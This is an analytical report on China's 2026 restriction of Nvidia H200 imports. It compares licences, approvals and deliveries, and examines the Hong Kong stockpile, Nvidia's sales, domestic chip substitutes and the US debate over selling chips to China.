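Each of the three explanations for the January order implies a different pattern of deliveries. If officials banned the chip to protect Chinese chipmakers, almost none should have arrived, however many Washington licensed. If they were bargaining with Washington, deliveries should have jumped after the two sides reached a deal. If they were holding the chips back until they had rules for rationing them, there should have been a gap, then small batches that officials approved for one buyer at a time.

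A very small ration can look like a ban for months, so the size and timing of each batch are more informative than the total.

### Licensed, approved, shipped and delivered

News reports give several kinds of figures for the H200. The largest are for American licences and Chinese import approvals, neither of which proves that any chips were shipped.

Even a chip that has reached its buyer may not have entered the mainland. American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so a chip sent there needs the same licence as one sent to Beijing. But Hong Kong is outside the mainland's customs border, so a chip can sit in a warehouse there without passing the officers who received the January instruction. An American official could correctly count that chip as an export to China even though it had not cleared mainland customs.

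| Date in 2026 | American licences | Chinese approvals | Shipped or sold | Reported in the mainland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late January | None reported | More than 400,000 chips for three companies, on unsettled terms | None reported | None |
| Mid-May | About 10 companies | Officials discouraging purchases | None | None |
| Mid-July | At least three more companies, for Nvidia and AMD chips | Limited purchases planned, perhaps under 200,000 chips | "Very few" | No separate figure |
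| 18 August | Up to 100,000 chips for each company | Case by case | First batches | About 20,000 |
| 25 October | No new figure | No new figure | $2.4 billion of Hopper products in three months | No new figure |
| 6 November | No new figure | No large-scale approval | About 600,000 chips reported in Hong Kong | About 10,000 each for several companies |
| 17 November | No new figure | No new figure | Nvidia no longer shipping | No new figure |

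### Licences without deliveries, February to July

The lack of deliveries in the first few weeks after the order is weak evidence about Chinese policy, because Nvidia did not report having American licences for many Chinese customers until mid-March.

Nvidia started the year with far more Hopper chips in stock than it delivered to China in the following months. Production therefore did not limit deliveries, even though Nvidia reportedly stopped making H200s for China for a time.

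By May the US Commerce Department had cleared around ten Chinese companies to buy up to 750,000 H200s in total, but Nvidia had delivered none. After that, American licensing cannot be the main reason these companies had no H200s, although the testing and customer checks that came with each licence could still have slowed the first shipments.

The best evidence for the first half of the year comes from Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who heads BIS. He told the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 14 July that shipments had begun but that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

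*US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that Kessler's answer covered Hong Kong as well as the mainland, and that he spoke of licensed shipments of "H200s and equivalents", which would include comparable chips such as AMD's. If that whole group was "trivial", as he put it, the number of H200s in the mainland was smaller still.

Kessler had some reason to make the number sound small, because Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, was attacking the administration at the same hearing for approving licences for advanced AI chips. But Kessler was speaking on the record to a committee that could call him back, and his department had given Congress a confidential list of H200 applications and their status. His testimony is much stronger evidence than an anonymous report. It does not cover smuggled chips, which have no licence.

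On the day of the hearing, Reuters reported that a unit of the telecoms equipment maker ZTE and two other Chinese companies had won American approval to buy advanced Nvidia and AMD chips. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) nevertheless described deliveries as negligible and pointed to continued scrutiny in Washington and Beijing.

That month The Information reported that China planned limited purchases, which might total fewer than 200,000 chips. Officials wanted companies to use the H200s for training and favor Chinese processors for inference. Even 200,000 chips would have been about a quarter of the number the United States had licensed by May.

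### The first batches

On 18 August the *Financial Times*, citing two people with knowledge of the matter, reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s in recent weeks. These are the first deliveries to the mainland for which anyone has given a number. A few other Chinese technology companies could soon get similar shipments, according to Deccan Chronicle.

Together the two companies had received about 20,000 chips. That was at most 5% of the more than 400,000 that officials had approved ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba to buy seven months earlier, in January. Each company had received a tenth of the 100,000 chips that Washington reportedly allowed it by then.

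Reuters' next count, on 6 November, was not much higher. One person told Reuters that several major Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s in the previous few months. If "several" means three to five, the total was 30,000 to 50,000 chips, or 7.5% to 12.5% of the January approvals. The 10,000 figure comes from one source, though three people confirmed to Reuters that China had let some chips in.

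Three people also said small quantities had travelled through intermediaries and indirect routes. They gave no number, and it is unclear whether any of those chips had an American licence. The number of official deliveries is therefore a minimum for how many H200s reached the mainland after the order.

### Why most of the licensed chips had to stay outside

As a condition of the August deliveries, Chinese officials wanted companies to keep most of their licensed H200s outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). A company licensed for 100,000 chips might bring in 10,000 and have to keep the other 90,000 outside.

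The condition helps domestic chipmakers because a company filling a data centre in the mainland still has to buy most of its chips from Huawei or another Chinese supplier. It restricts where the chips are but not who may use them, so an engineer in Beijing can train a model over a network connection on chips in another city.

Regulators told companies that they could ship the chips to Hong Kong. Accounts differ on whether the companies had a choice. Deccan Chronicle describes Hong Kong as a permitted destination, but the headline of Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* says that most licensed chips "must stay" there and that Hong Kong cannot power them.

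An H200 draws up to 700 watts, so 10,000 of them need about 7 megawatts, which one large data centre can supply. A single company's remaining 90,000 chips would need about 63 megawatts. Ten such companies would need about 630 megawatts, roughly the output of a large generating unit at a power station, and cooling and other server parts would add to that. Hong Kong is short of land for large data centres, and connecting them to the grid usually takes years.

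Companies could not easily take the chips to another country instead. The American rule requires exporters to describe the security at the customer's site, which ties each licensed chip to a known location. US restrictions of 16 November also made several obvious alternatives in Southeast Asia harder to use. In practice, companies allowed to keep chips outside the mainland could therefore only store most of them.

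### What Nvidia's sales imply

Nvidia's own accounts are a check on the anonymous reports. Kress told investors on 17 November that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper data-centre products to China in the quarter ending 25 October, according to AsiaOne. Executives who mislead investors about sales risk legal action, so this is the most reliable figure for the second half of the year.

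She gave the amount in dollars, so the number of chips depends on the price:

| Average price per chip | Chips sold for $2.4 billion | Share of the 400,000 approved in January |
|---|---|---|
| $27,000, as quoted in December 2025 | 89,000 | 22% |
| $33,750, if Nvidia added the 25% duty | 71,000 | 18% |
| $48,000 | 50,000 | 12.5% |

If Nvidia charged the December price, it sold roughly twice as many chips as Reuters' sources counted in the mainland. Price may explain some of the difference, because Nvidia could have charged more by the autumn, and "data-centre products" may include complete systems, which cost more per chip. Hong Kong probably accounts for some of it too. Nvidia has long grouped the city with mainland China when it reports revenue, so a chip that a Chinese company bought and left in Hong Kong would count as a sale to China.

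The figure of 89,000 is thus a reasonable ceiling for official deliveries to the mainland in that quarter. It would be too low only if Nvidia had cut its price, which is unlikely because the same chips were selling for far more on the unofficial market. Based on Kessler's testimony, very few could have been officially delivered before that quarter.

Licensed Hopper sales to China made up 2.2% of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue that Nvidia reported for the quarter.

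These shipments also exceeded Nvidia's forecast. In August, the company forecast revenue of about $108 billion for the quarter, assuming no sales of data-centre computing products to China, although it had already begun delivering H200s there (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China*). Nvidia evidently could not predict what Beijing would let in and preferred not to count on those sales.

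Nvidia (2026) made the same assumption for the following quarter, and Kress announced the halt in shipments without giving a reason. Harvey Jones, Nvidia's newly appointed chair, came closest to explaining it when he said the board knew that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). His remark could refer to either government.

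### The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong

Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters in November that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland, according to AsiaOne. This is the largest figure reported and one of the hardest to reconcile with the others. Nvidia, the Hong Kong government, the Chinese ministries and the technology companies did not respond to Reuters' request for comment.

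At $27,000 each, the 600,000 chips in the stockpile would be worth $16.2 billion, nearly seven times Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper sales to China in the previous quarter. Nvidia cannot have booked most of these chips as sales by 25 October, because $2.4 billion for the whole stockpile would work out at $4,000 a chip. In mid-July, Kessler described exports to Hong Kong and the mainland as trivial, so nearly all of any licensed stockpile must have arrived in less than four months.

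Nvidia may have moved the chips to Hong Kong while still owning them. A company normally records a sale when the customer takes control of the goods, so chips in Nvidia's own warehouse would count as inventory. The quantity is possible under the American licences, which allowed ten companies to buy between 750,000 and a million chips. It would also be within CNAS's estimate of the overall cap.

The American duty makes this explanation less plausible. The non-refundable 25% charge on 600,000 chips valued at $27,000 each comes to about $4 billion. Nvidia made $65.3 billion in net income that quarter and could afford the charge, but spending that much on chips Beijing had not agreed to admit would have been odd.

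Some of the chips may belong to other firms that obtained them without a licence for China. The number may also be wrong. Nvidia's reported stock in December 2025, excluding GH200s, was also about 600,000 chips. Nvidia may have sent that stock to Hong Kong, or somebody may have repeated an old inventory figure as a new one. A large stockpile probably exists, given that companies were told to leave most of their chips outside the mainland, but its size is much less certain than the sales figure.

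If Nvidia owns the chips, it may eventually have to write down their value, as it did with its H20 stock when Washington stopped those sales in 2025. It does not seem to have done so on a large scale by late October. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of its products, is about 75%, so 600,000 H200s might have cost it some $4 billion to make. Writing them all off would have cut the quarter's margin by about 3.5 percentage points, but it fell by only 0.2 points, to 74.8%.

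Nvidia expects its margin to fall to between 71% and 72% in the following quarter. The drop is large enough to include a charge of this size, but Nvidia gives no reason for it in the outlook, and the launch of Vera Rubin could lower margins just as much.

Nvidia does not need the Chinese orders. Its data-centre revenue was $89.0 billion in the second quarter and rose by $18.6 billion over the next three months (Nvidia, 2026). That increase is more than the entire stockpile would sell for at the December price.

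If 600,000 H200s are already in Hong Kong, Chinese officials could still let them into the mainland despite the halt in Nvidia's shipments from the United States. That would be about 30 times the roughly 20,000 that entered from January to August.

### Which pattern the deliveries fit

Deliveries until July look consistent with a ban. About ten companies had American permission to buy H200s by May, but in July Kessler still described exports as trivial. In August, two of China's largest technology companies received 10,000 chips each with the Chinese government's consent, which is inconsistent with an outright ban.

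The evidence supports the bargaining view least. Deliveries did not jump after Trump's visit to Beijing in May. The first sizeable batches arrived in the summer, before Xi went to Washington in September, and in November Reuters' source still put the figure at about 10,000 chips per company, the same as in August. Nvidia reports revenue by quarter, so a rise in October might not show up in its results. But any such rise was too small to be called a large-scale approval, and Nvidia had stopped shipping by the time Trump landed in Shenzhen.

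Rationing fits the evidence from the second half of the year well. ByteDance and Tencent received batches of about the same size, which suggests that officials set the amount, since companies of different sizes with different plans would be unlikely to order the same number of chips. The NDRC also decided on purchases case by case, as one would expect under rationing.

The ration was much smaller than officials had described. Deliveries of 30,000 to 50,000 chips would be 15% to 25% of the 200,000 that The Information reported in July as a possible upper limit, and even the number implied by Nvidia's sales at the December price is less than half of that limit. If the agency had merely been slow to write its rules, it would have had little reason to keep the other chips in Hong Kong once it had begun approving purchases. The deliveries after July are consistent with officials deliberately keeping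 the ration small and leaving most of the mainland market to Chinese chips.

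## What Chinese AI developers used instead

Because so few H200s reached the mainland, Chinese AI developers bought many more domestic chips in 2026 than in 2025, but Chinese chipmakers could not meet the demand. Developers also bought weaker Nvidia cards, paid high prices for chips on the unofficial market and rented newer Nvidia chips in other countries.

### The rise in domestic chip sales

The best count for 2026 comes from the market research firm IDC and covers AI chips shipped to data centres in China from January to June. TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) gives IDC's shipment figures for Nvidia and Huawei and the market shares of four smaller Chinese suppliers. Together they imply a market of about two million chips, and the approximate figures below are based on that total.

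| Supplier | Chips shipped, January–June 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 678,000 | 34% |
| Huawei | 572,000 | 28% |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | about 140,000 | 7% |
| Cambricon | about 100,000 | 5% |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | about 80,000 | 4% |
| Hygon | about 60,000 | 3% |
| All others | about 380,000 | 19% |

Huawei's shipments nearly doubled from just over 300,000 chips in the same months of 2025. Nvidia's fell by 44%, which means it had shipped about 1.2 million a year earlier. Nvidia shipped some 530,000 fewer chips than in that period, while Huawei shipped at most 270,000 more.

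Officials protecting Chinese chipmakers would have wanted this shift, but the January order cannot have caused Nvidia's fall. Nvidia had no legal H200 sales to China in the first half of 2025. It still sold the H20 there early that year, but it had lost most of that business before the order. At most, the order kept Nvidia from winning back customers.

According to 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same figures, IDC also does not say which chips make up Nvidia's 34%, or whether they include the B200 and B300, Blackwell chips that Washington does not allow Nvidia to sell to China. Hardly any can have been licensed H200s, since the head of BIS was still calling those exports trivial in July.

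Huang, by contrast, has said Nvidia's share of the Chinese data-centre market fell to effectively nothing, according to Reuters' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). He may have meant only licensed sales of data-centre chips, while IDC may have counted workstation cards or chips from the unofficial market.

Forecasts for the whole year vary just as widely. ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) cites the brokerage Bernstein, which expected Nvidia's share to shrink from about 40% in 2025 to around 8%, while Huawei's grew to about 50%. By IDC's count, Nvidia's share could fall that far only if the market reached about 8.5 million chips for the year and Nvidia shipped nothing after June. Bernstein was probably either measuring something else, such as the value of sales, or underestimating Nvidia. The Tom's Hardware headline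 *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* is also hard to reconcile with IDC's count if it refers to the near future.

### Why domestic supply fell short

China Money Network's *China's Struggle to Reduce Dependency on Nvidia Amid AI Chip Shortage* (2026) forecasts that Chinese chipmakers will supply about 3.5 million AI chips in 2026, more than double their 2025 output. It puts demand above five million, leaving a gap of at least 1.5 million.

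The estimate of 3.5 million domestic chips for the year may be optimistic. Based on IDC's figures, all suppliers other than Nvidia shipped about 1.3 million chips in the first half, so Chinese companies would have to supply at least 2.2 million in the second. About one million of the 3.5 million would come from factories outside China, and American controls could cut off that supply.

The main difficulty inside China is manufacturing. Export controls prevent SMIC, the country's largest contract chipmaker, from buying the extreme ultraviolet machines that TSMC uses to print the finest circuits. SMIC makes advanced chips on older machines, which must print some layers several times. Each extra pass takes factory time and adds another chance of a defect. If half the chips on a silicon wafer fail, SMIC needs twice as many wafers as it would if they all worked.

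AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. South Korean and American companies dominate production, and the United States restricted exports of this memory to China in December 2024. Chinese manufacturers are developing their own but started years later. A Chinese chipmaker can therefore have finished processors that it cannot sell because it lacks the memory for them. It is unclear whether memory or processor manufacturing limited output more in 2026.

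Because domestic chips were so scarce, the order probably did little for Huawei's sales. Less established suppliers may have gained more. *China AI Chips Sales Surge 2000% as Huawei Leads Shift* (Hart, 2026) reports that the chipmaker Biren's revenue rose by nearly 2,000% in the first half of 2026, from less than $10 million to $183.9 million. Hart attributes the growth to customers switching after export controls tightened.

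According to market sources cited in *China chip substitution accelerates as chill effect looms* (Liu, 2026), China's AI giants were buying more domestic chips and faced direct pressure from Beijing to use them. China Money Network says the AI developers DeepSeek and Zhipu were reportedly building data centres with large numbers of Huawei chips. Such projects should bring Huawei the software benefits that protection was meant to produce, but sales figures do not measure those benefits.

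### How Huawei's chips compare with the H200

Huawei's Ascend 910C achieves an estimated 60–70% of the performance of Nvidia's H100 in language model inference, according to Hart. DeepSeek's researchers had found a similar figure of 60%. The H200 has about 43% more memory bandwidth than the H100, so the 910C would achieve only about 42–49% of the H200's performance on tasks limited by memory bandwidth.

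Huawei's newer Ascend 950 series is closer. Industry analysts told the Associated Press that by some measures it was roughly comparable to the H200, ABC News reports. The specifications Huawei announced in September 2025 show which measures favour it. The company planned two versions, one for early 2026 and the other for the end of the year:

| | H200 | Ascend 950PR | Ascend 950DT |
|---|---|---|---|
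| Planned release | Already on sale | Early 2026 | Late 2026 |
| Dense 8-bit operations per second | 1,979 trillion | 1,000 trillion | 1,000 trillion |
| Memory | 141 GB | 128 GB | 144 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.8 TB/s | 1.6 TB/s | 4.0 TB/s |

The 950DT nearly matches the H200 in memory, but the 950DT and 950PR each have only about half the H200's processing power. Huawei designed the 950PR mainly for the first stage of inference, in which a model reads the user's prompt. This stage needs a lot of arithmetic but relatively little memory bandwidth, so Huawei could use cheaper memory. It intended the 950DT for training and for generating answers. Huawei's schedule left Chinese developers without the 950DT for most of 2026.

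### Domestic chips for inference, H200s for training

This explains why officials could ask companies in July to run their models on domestic chips while letting them buy some H200s for training. A company serving a finished model can spread users' requests across many separate groups of chips, so a fault in one group does not stop the others. If a Huawei chip handles half as many requests as an H200, the company can buy twice as many Huawei chips, though it pays more for electricity and space.

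Slow or faulty chips are a much bigger problem in a large training run. Thousands of chips work on the same model and repeatedly exchange results, so one slow or faulty chip can delay all the others. Doubling the number of chips to make up for weaker ones also increases the communication between them and the likely number of failures.

The software favours the same division. A company can adapt a finished model to Huawei's platform once and then use it for millions of requests. For training, it must move its whole development process, including tools that its engineers change constantly. *Beijing Wants Nvidia Out But China's AI Developers Aren't Ready* (2026), which summarises a *South China Morning Post* article, cites one researcher's estimate that moving an established operation to Ascend chips could add at least 50% to a project's time and cost. That increase should shrink as engineers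 gain experience with Huawei's tools.

By July, Chinese companies together held more than half of the domestic AI chip market, but Nvidia still led in training the most advanced models, according to *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026).

The division between training and inference is harder to apply to reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that score well. Producing the attempts is inference, but it takes place during training. A company can also switch H200s overnight from training to serving users. Officials could ask a buyer what it planned to do with its chips, but checking its answer would take regular access to its data centres.

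### The unofficial market

Chinese buyers were getting H200s before Washington allowed the sales. In December 2025 Reuters reviewed more than 100 tenders and academic papers and found that dozens of universities and research institutes had bought the chip or tried to. Reuters' *How Chinese entities are already using Nvidia’s powerful H200 AI chips* describes a laboratory at Beijing Jiaotong University with eight H200s. Researchers at the state-backed Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and three universities used four to train a model that detects AI-generated images.

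Some projects were much larger. A company owned by a county government in Jiangsu province sought 384 H200s, and a plan in Xinjiang called for more than 8,000. A tender or plan shows only that somebody wanted the chips, so the review is much better evidence of small purchases than of large clusters. The review also covers the period before the January order, so it cannot show whether the order reduced the trade.

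A second Reuters review, of 26 procurement and corporate records from 2026, shows that the trade continued. *Exclusive-PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (Baptista, 2026) reports that Northwestern Polytechnical University bought two H200s in October for a total of 874,700 yuan, or about $61,500 each. The university conducts military research and has been on an American trade blacklist since 2001. It bought the chips for its management school from a domestic supplier. The records contain little information about where the chips came from, and they could have entered China before January.

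The same university also rented H200s. In January its cybersecurity school awarded two seven-month contracts, each worth about 441,000 yuan, for servers with eight H200s each. If each contract covered one server, the school paid about 11 yuan per chip per hour. That rate is plausible, because another supplier offered the similar but weaker H800 at 10 yuan an hour.

At the end of October, a server with eight H200s was on sale in mainland China for more than 6 million yuan, about three times the price a year earlier, according to a person Reuters interviewed for AsiaOne's report on the Hong Kong stockpile. That implies a price of about 2 million yuan in late 2025. A regulatory filing from that time supports this estimate. In it, a company in Hubei province budgeted 307 million yuan for a project with 128 H200 servers, or 2.4 million each. At the January rent, 6 million yuan would have rented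 a server for almost eight years, though rents had probably risen by then too.

The price increase is a sign of severe scarcity, but it does not measure the effect of the Chinese order. Nvidia could not legally sell H200s to China in October 2025 either, so the order did not remove a legal supply that had been keeping prices down. Rising demand must explain part of the increase, along with any tightening of the unofficial supply by American prosecutors or Chinese customs. The order did, however, keep out hundreds of thousands of licensed chips that would probably have lowered the price.

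### The rush for workstation cards

In October 2026 Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 cards, at about $11,400 each. Nvidia designed the card for powerful desktop computers, and it was among the strongest products the company could still sell to China under American rules. Two of Reuters' sources said that orders from all Chinese customers exceeded six million.

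Most of those orders will go unfilled. One source said Nvidia could make no more than three million of the cards worldwide in 2027, and another said partners might receive only 5–10% of what they had requested. That would be 300,000 to 600,000 of the six million cards. Customers who expect only a tenth of their order have a reason to ask for ten times what they need, so actual demand is probably below six million.

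The RTX Pro 5500 is a poor substitute for the H200 in large training runs. Workstation cards generally lack the fast direct links that let data-centre chips exchange results, so connecting thousands of them wastes much of their processing power. They are more useful for inference with smaller models, which can run on one or a few cards. Developers could not get the RTX Pro 5500 in 2026, because deliveries were due to start only after the end of the year. In the meantime, China Money Network reports, Chinese companies were buying older workstation cards, including the RTX Pro 6000D, which officials had told them in September 2025 to stop buying.

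Nvidia blamed "outdated" American controls for the rush to order RTX PRO 5500s, according to Stan (2026), in *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s*. Those controls explain why the companies could not buy Blackwell data-centre chips, but not why ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered millions of weaker cards when all three had American permission to buy H200s. Beijing may obstruct those orders too, since regulators were already examining whether companies needed the cards.

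### Computing power rented abroad

Data centres outside China were the best replacement for H200s in training large models. China Money Network reported that Tencent had agreed to lease 100,000 AI chips in Southeast Asia from the American company Oracle, and that ByteDance and Alibaba were seeking similar deals. The 100,000 chips are ten times the number of H200s that Tencent had reportedly received in mainland China by August. Some of these data centres have B300s, which are far more powerful than the H200. Hart estimates that the 910C processes 4-bit numbers, a format developers use mainly for inference, at about a seventh of the B300's speed.

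The customs order could not stop chips that stayed abroad, so it sent some demand to foreign data centres with Nvidia chips instead of to Huawei. If officials wanted Chinese developers to stop depending on American technology, this was a serious gap in the policy. Washington could also end the arrangement, and its rule of 16 November restricted this kind of remote access. EconoTimes' *China Seeks to Push Out Nvidia but Still Needs U.S. AI Chips*, which covers a Heritage Foundation commentary, says Beijing wants Nvidia out eventually but still needs its chips for now. It describes the limits on remote access as a threat to that plan.

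### What the shortage cost developers

Chinese technology companies had plenty of money but could not buy enough computing power. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent could more than double their combined capital spending to around $104 billion in 2026, according to China Money Network. Yet in May, Reuters reported that many Chinese AI services were rationing access.

Early in the year, Wei Shaojun said that importing advanced chips could relieve the pressure on AI research, although he is vice chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents the industry that an import ban would protect. MERICS, which cites Wei's remark, judged that Chinese chips were not yet plentiful or powerful enough to meet domestic demand, especially from companies building large general-purpose models.

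In late November, Tencent and Alibaba warned of delays and possible cuts to their expansion plans, according to *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026). They expected the new American rules to slow the development of Chinese models.

There is no public estimate of how far the missing H200s set back any particular model. As a rough calculation, a developer that could train a model in three weeks on the 100,000 H200s that Washington allowed it would need at least six months on the 10,000 that Beijing let in. In practice the delay would be much shorter for the largest companies, which had other Nvidia chips and could rent more abroad. Smaller developers with no foreign data centres had fewer ways to replace the missing chips.

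### Separating the Chinese block from the American controls

The US government kept Blackwell chips out of mainland China and limited the equipment and memory that Chinese chipmakers could buy. It also delayed H200 sales early in the year, but by May it had licensed up to 750,000 of the chips, leaving China's own restrictions as the main obstacle to buying them.

Those 750,000 chips are roughly the most that developers could have lost to Beijing's policy in 2026. They equal about half of the estimated gap of 1.5 million chips between demand and domestic supply. They have the processing power of about 990,000 of Huawei's 910Cs, which is two-thirds of the gap if developers would otherwise have filled it with 910Cs. The actual loss was probably smaller, because Nvidia had only about 600,000 H200s in stock at the start of the year and American testing would have slowed deliveries.

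Even if China had admitted every licensed H200, its developers would still have been short of chips and unable to buy Nvidia's best ones. American export controls therefore probably account for more of the shortage than the Chinese block does. This estimate is uncertain because the shortage figure leaves out an unknown number of chips that companies obtained in other ways. The 678,000 Nvidia chips that IDC counted for the first half of the year would alone cover nearly half of the shortage.

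The available figures also don't show how much of the growth in Huawei's sales each government caused. American controls, Chinese pressure to buy domestic chips and rising demand for AI all pushed companies towards Huawei at the same time. Comparing companies that received H200s with similar ones that did not would help, but neither the companies nor the NDRC has published what each company bought.

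## What the order means for the American dispute over selling chips to China

For years, Republicans and Democrats agreed that China should not have the best AI chips. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, the Trump administration replaced that consensus with the theory that the United States gains more by selling chips to China than by leaving the market to Chinese manufacturers. Supporters and opponents of the sales could both cite the January order to support their positions.

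### The case for selling

David Sacks and Jensen Huang were the best-known advocates of the sales. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If Washington licenses H200s, Chinese companies will buy them in large numbers.
2. Developers who have H200s will keep working with Nvidia's software, and Chinese chipmakers will have fewer customers and less reason to catch up.
3. This dependence is worth more to the United States than what Chinese developers could achieve with the chips would cost it.
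4. The United States should therefore license the sales.

Sacks relied mainly on the second premise. In January, Reuters reported that he and others thought exports would discourage Chinese competitors from trying harder to match Nvidia's most advanced designs. Huang put more weight on the Chinese market itself, and told a podcaster in April that conceding it would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, his written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, Huang (2026) also said that America should get the most advanced chips first and have more of them than any other country, so his case for selling to China covers only older chips such as the H200.

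The order bears most directly on the first premise. Chinese companies did want the chips, but their government could refuse on their behalf.

A supporter of the sales could still cite the order as evidence for the second premise, that sales would hurt Huawei. If officials kept the H200 out to protect Huawei, they apparently agreed with Sacks on this point. But the better the strategy would work, the more reason Beijing has to block it. A government planning for the next decade may reject the dependence on a foreign supplier that a company might accept to train a model this year.

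Supporters could answer that the offer does the United States little harm even if Beijing turns it down, because Chinese developers would be short of chips by their own government's decision. This is a reasonable defence of the licences, but it abandons the original argument that sales would make Chinese developers dependent on American chips. The United States would instead be gaining from China's refusal to buy.

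In December, Huang was still warning that American restrictions could help Huawei build a protected market, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). But in 2026 Huawei got much of that protection from Beijing while the American licences went largely unused, so an American ban would have changed little for Huawei that year.

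### The case against selling

Opponents reason from China's shortage of computing power:

1. Licensed H200s would add greatly to the computing power available in China.
2. Chinese AI companies and the Chinese military would use it in ways that harm the United States, and licence conditions could not prevent this.
3. The harm would outweigh the revenue and any influence that the sales bring.
4. The United States should therefore refuse the licences.

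The most detailed numbers are in McGuire's *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations. McGuire worked on technology at the US National Security Council from 2022 to 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *America's AI chip rules keep changing*, so he was in government when Washington introduced the first of these controls.

He estimates that the American cap would let China buy around one million H200s. His figure is higher than CNAS's 850,000 because he assumes that Nvidia sold two million H200s in the United States alone rather than worldwide. One million H200s would be enough to build the largest AI data centre in the world. They would also increase the computing power that China installs in 2026 by 250% over what it would install using only its own chips. The rule might also allow a million older H100s, which would double the increase.

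CNAS (2026) reached a similar result using a different method. It calculated that the rule would let in computing power equal to almost 900,000 H200 chips, over twice what it expected Chinese factories to produce that year.

On the second premise, McGuire notes that the most likely buyers include Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek, which he says have documented relationships with China's military and security services. The US Department of Defense lists Tencent as a "Chinese Military Company". An exporter would have to certify that such a customer denies the military access to its chips, but the Commerce Department has few ways to prove that an exporter knew its certification was false. McGuire concludes that the United States should sell China no AI chips.

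Lawmakers made the military argument more bluntly on 21 January, a week after the customs order became public. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said Nvidia wanted to sell millions of chips to "Chinese military companies like Alibaba and Tencent", according to the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026). John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, called advanced AI chips "foundational to economic growth and military power" in that committee's *House Committee Passes Legislation Protecting American Technology* (2026).

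The order bears on the opponents' first premise. McGuire's 250% is what China would gain if it took every chip on offer.

### If Beijing admits only a few chips

McGuire's figures imply that Chinese chips alone would have added the equivalent of about 400,000 H200s in 2026. Against that baseline, the actual deliveries look small:

| H200s reaching mainland China | Increase in computing power installed in 2026 |
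|---|---|
| 1,000,000 (McGuire's estimate of the cap) | 250% |
| 600,000 (the reported Hong Kong stockpile) | 150% |
| 89,000 (the ceiling implied by Nvidia's sales) | 22% |
| 30,000–50,000 (probable official deliveries) | 7.5–12.5% |

Even these percentages may be too high. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in the first half of the year, by IDC's count. If all of them had been Ascend 910Cs, their combined rated processing power would have equaled that of about 433,000 H200s, which is more than McGuire's implied figure for all Chinese chipmakers over the whole year. Some were probably weaker models, but he seems to have underestimated Chinese production. If that production were equivalent to 800,000 H200s, a million H200s would add 125%.

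The harm that opponents of the sales fear therefore fell along with deliveries, but more for some uses than others. A small supply considerably slows the training of the largest models, which takes tens of thousands of chips each, but a military laboratory adapting an existing model may need only a few dozen. The companies that received H200s in August, ByteDance and Tencent, were also among those whose access most worried Washington.

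China rationed H200s by keeping them for training and using Chinese chips for inference. This also reduced the benefit supporters of the sales had hoped for, because Huawei kept the customers it could already serve. Under such a policy, the United States gives up some of its lead in training and gets little of the market share that was supposed to make up for it.

Beijing can refuse H200s while domestic production grows and admit them later if it falls short, for example because Huawei's next chip is late or a rival laboratory makes a breakthrough. If the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong exist, releasing them would add as much computing power as McGuire expected Chinese chipmakers to supply in a year and a half. A low count of H200s entering China in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that the licences are safe.

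The H200 is ageing, however, so the chips become less valuable to Beijing the longer it waits. Washington can also withdraw its licences, although that would have less effect on chips that Chinese companies already own in Hong Kong.

McGuire also raises an objection that does not depend on how many H200s China accepts. He calculates that if Washington applied the same 50% formula to Blackwell chips in 2027, it could permit the sale of 2.5 million Blackwell GB300s. China would then install more than eleven times as much computing power that year as it could with its own chips alone. Beijing's refusal of the H200 might make such an offer more likely if Washington concluded that it had to sell something better.

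### What Congress did in 2026

Mast had introduced the AI Overwatch Act in December 2025, after Trump announced the H200 sales. Under the bill, Mast's committee and its counterpart in the Senate, the Banking Committee, would have 30 days to examine a chip licence and could stop it, according to Reuters' *House GOP Pushes Bill to Control AI Chip Shipments to China* (2026). Mast's committee compares this to the reviews of foreign arms sales that Congress has carried out since 1976. The Commerce Department would also have to refuse licences for any chip more powerful than the H200, according to Tech Policy Press. The H200 could still go to China, and the bill would write into law some of the Commerce Department's security conditions for exporting it.

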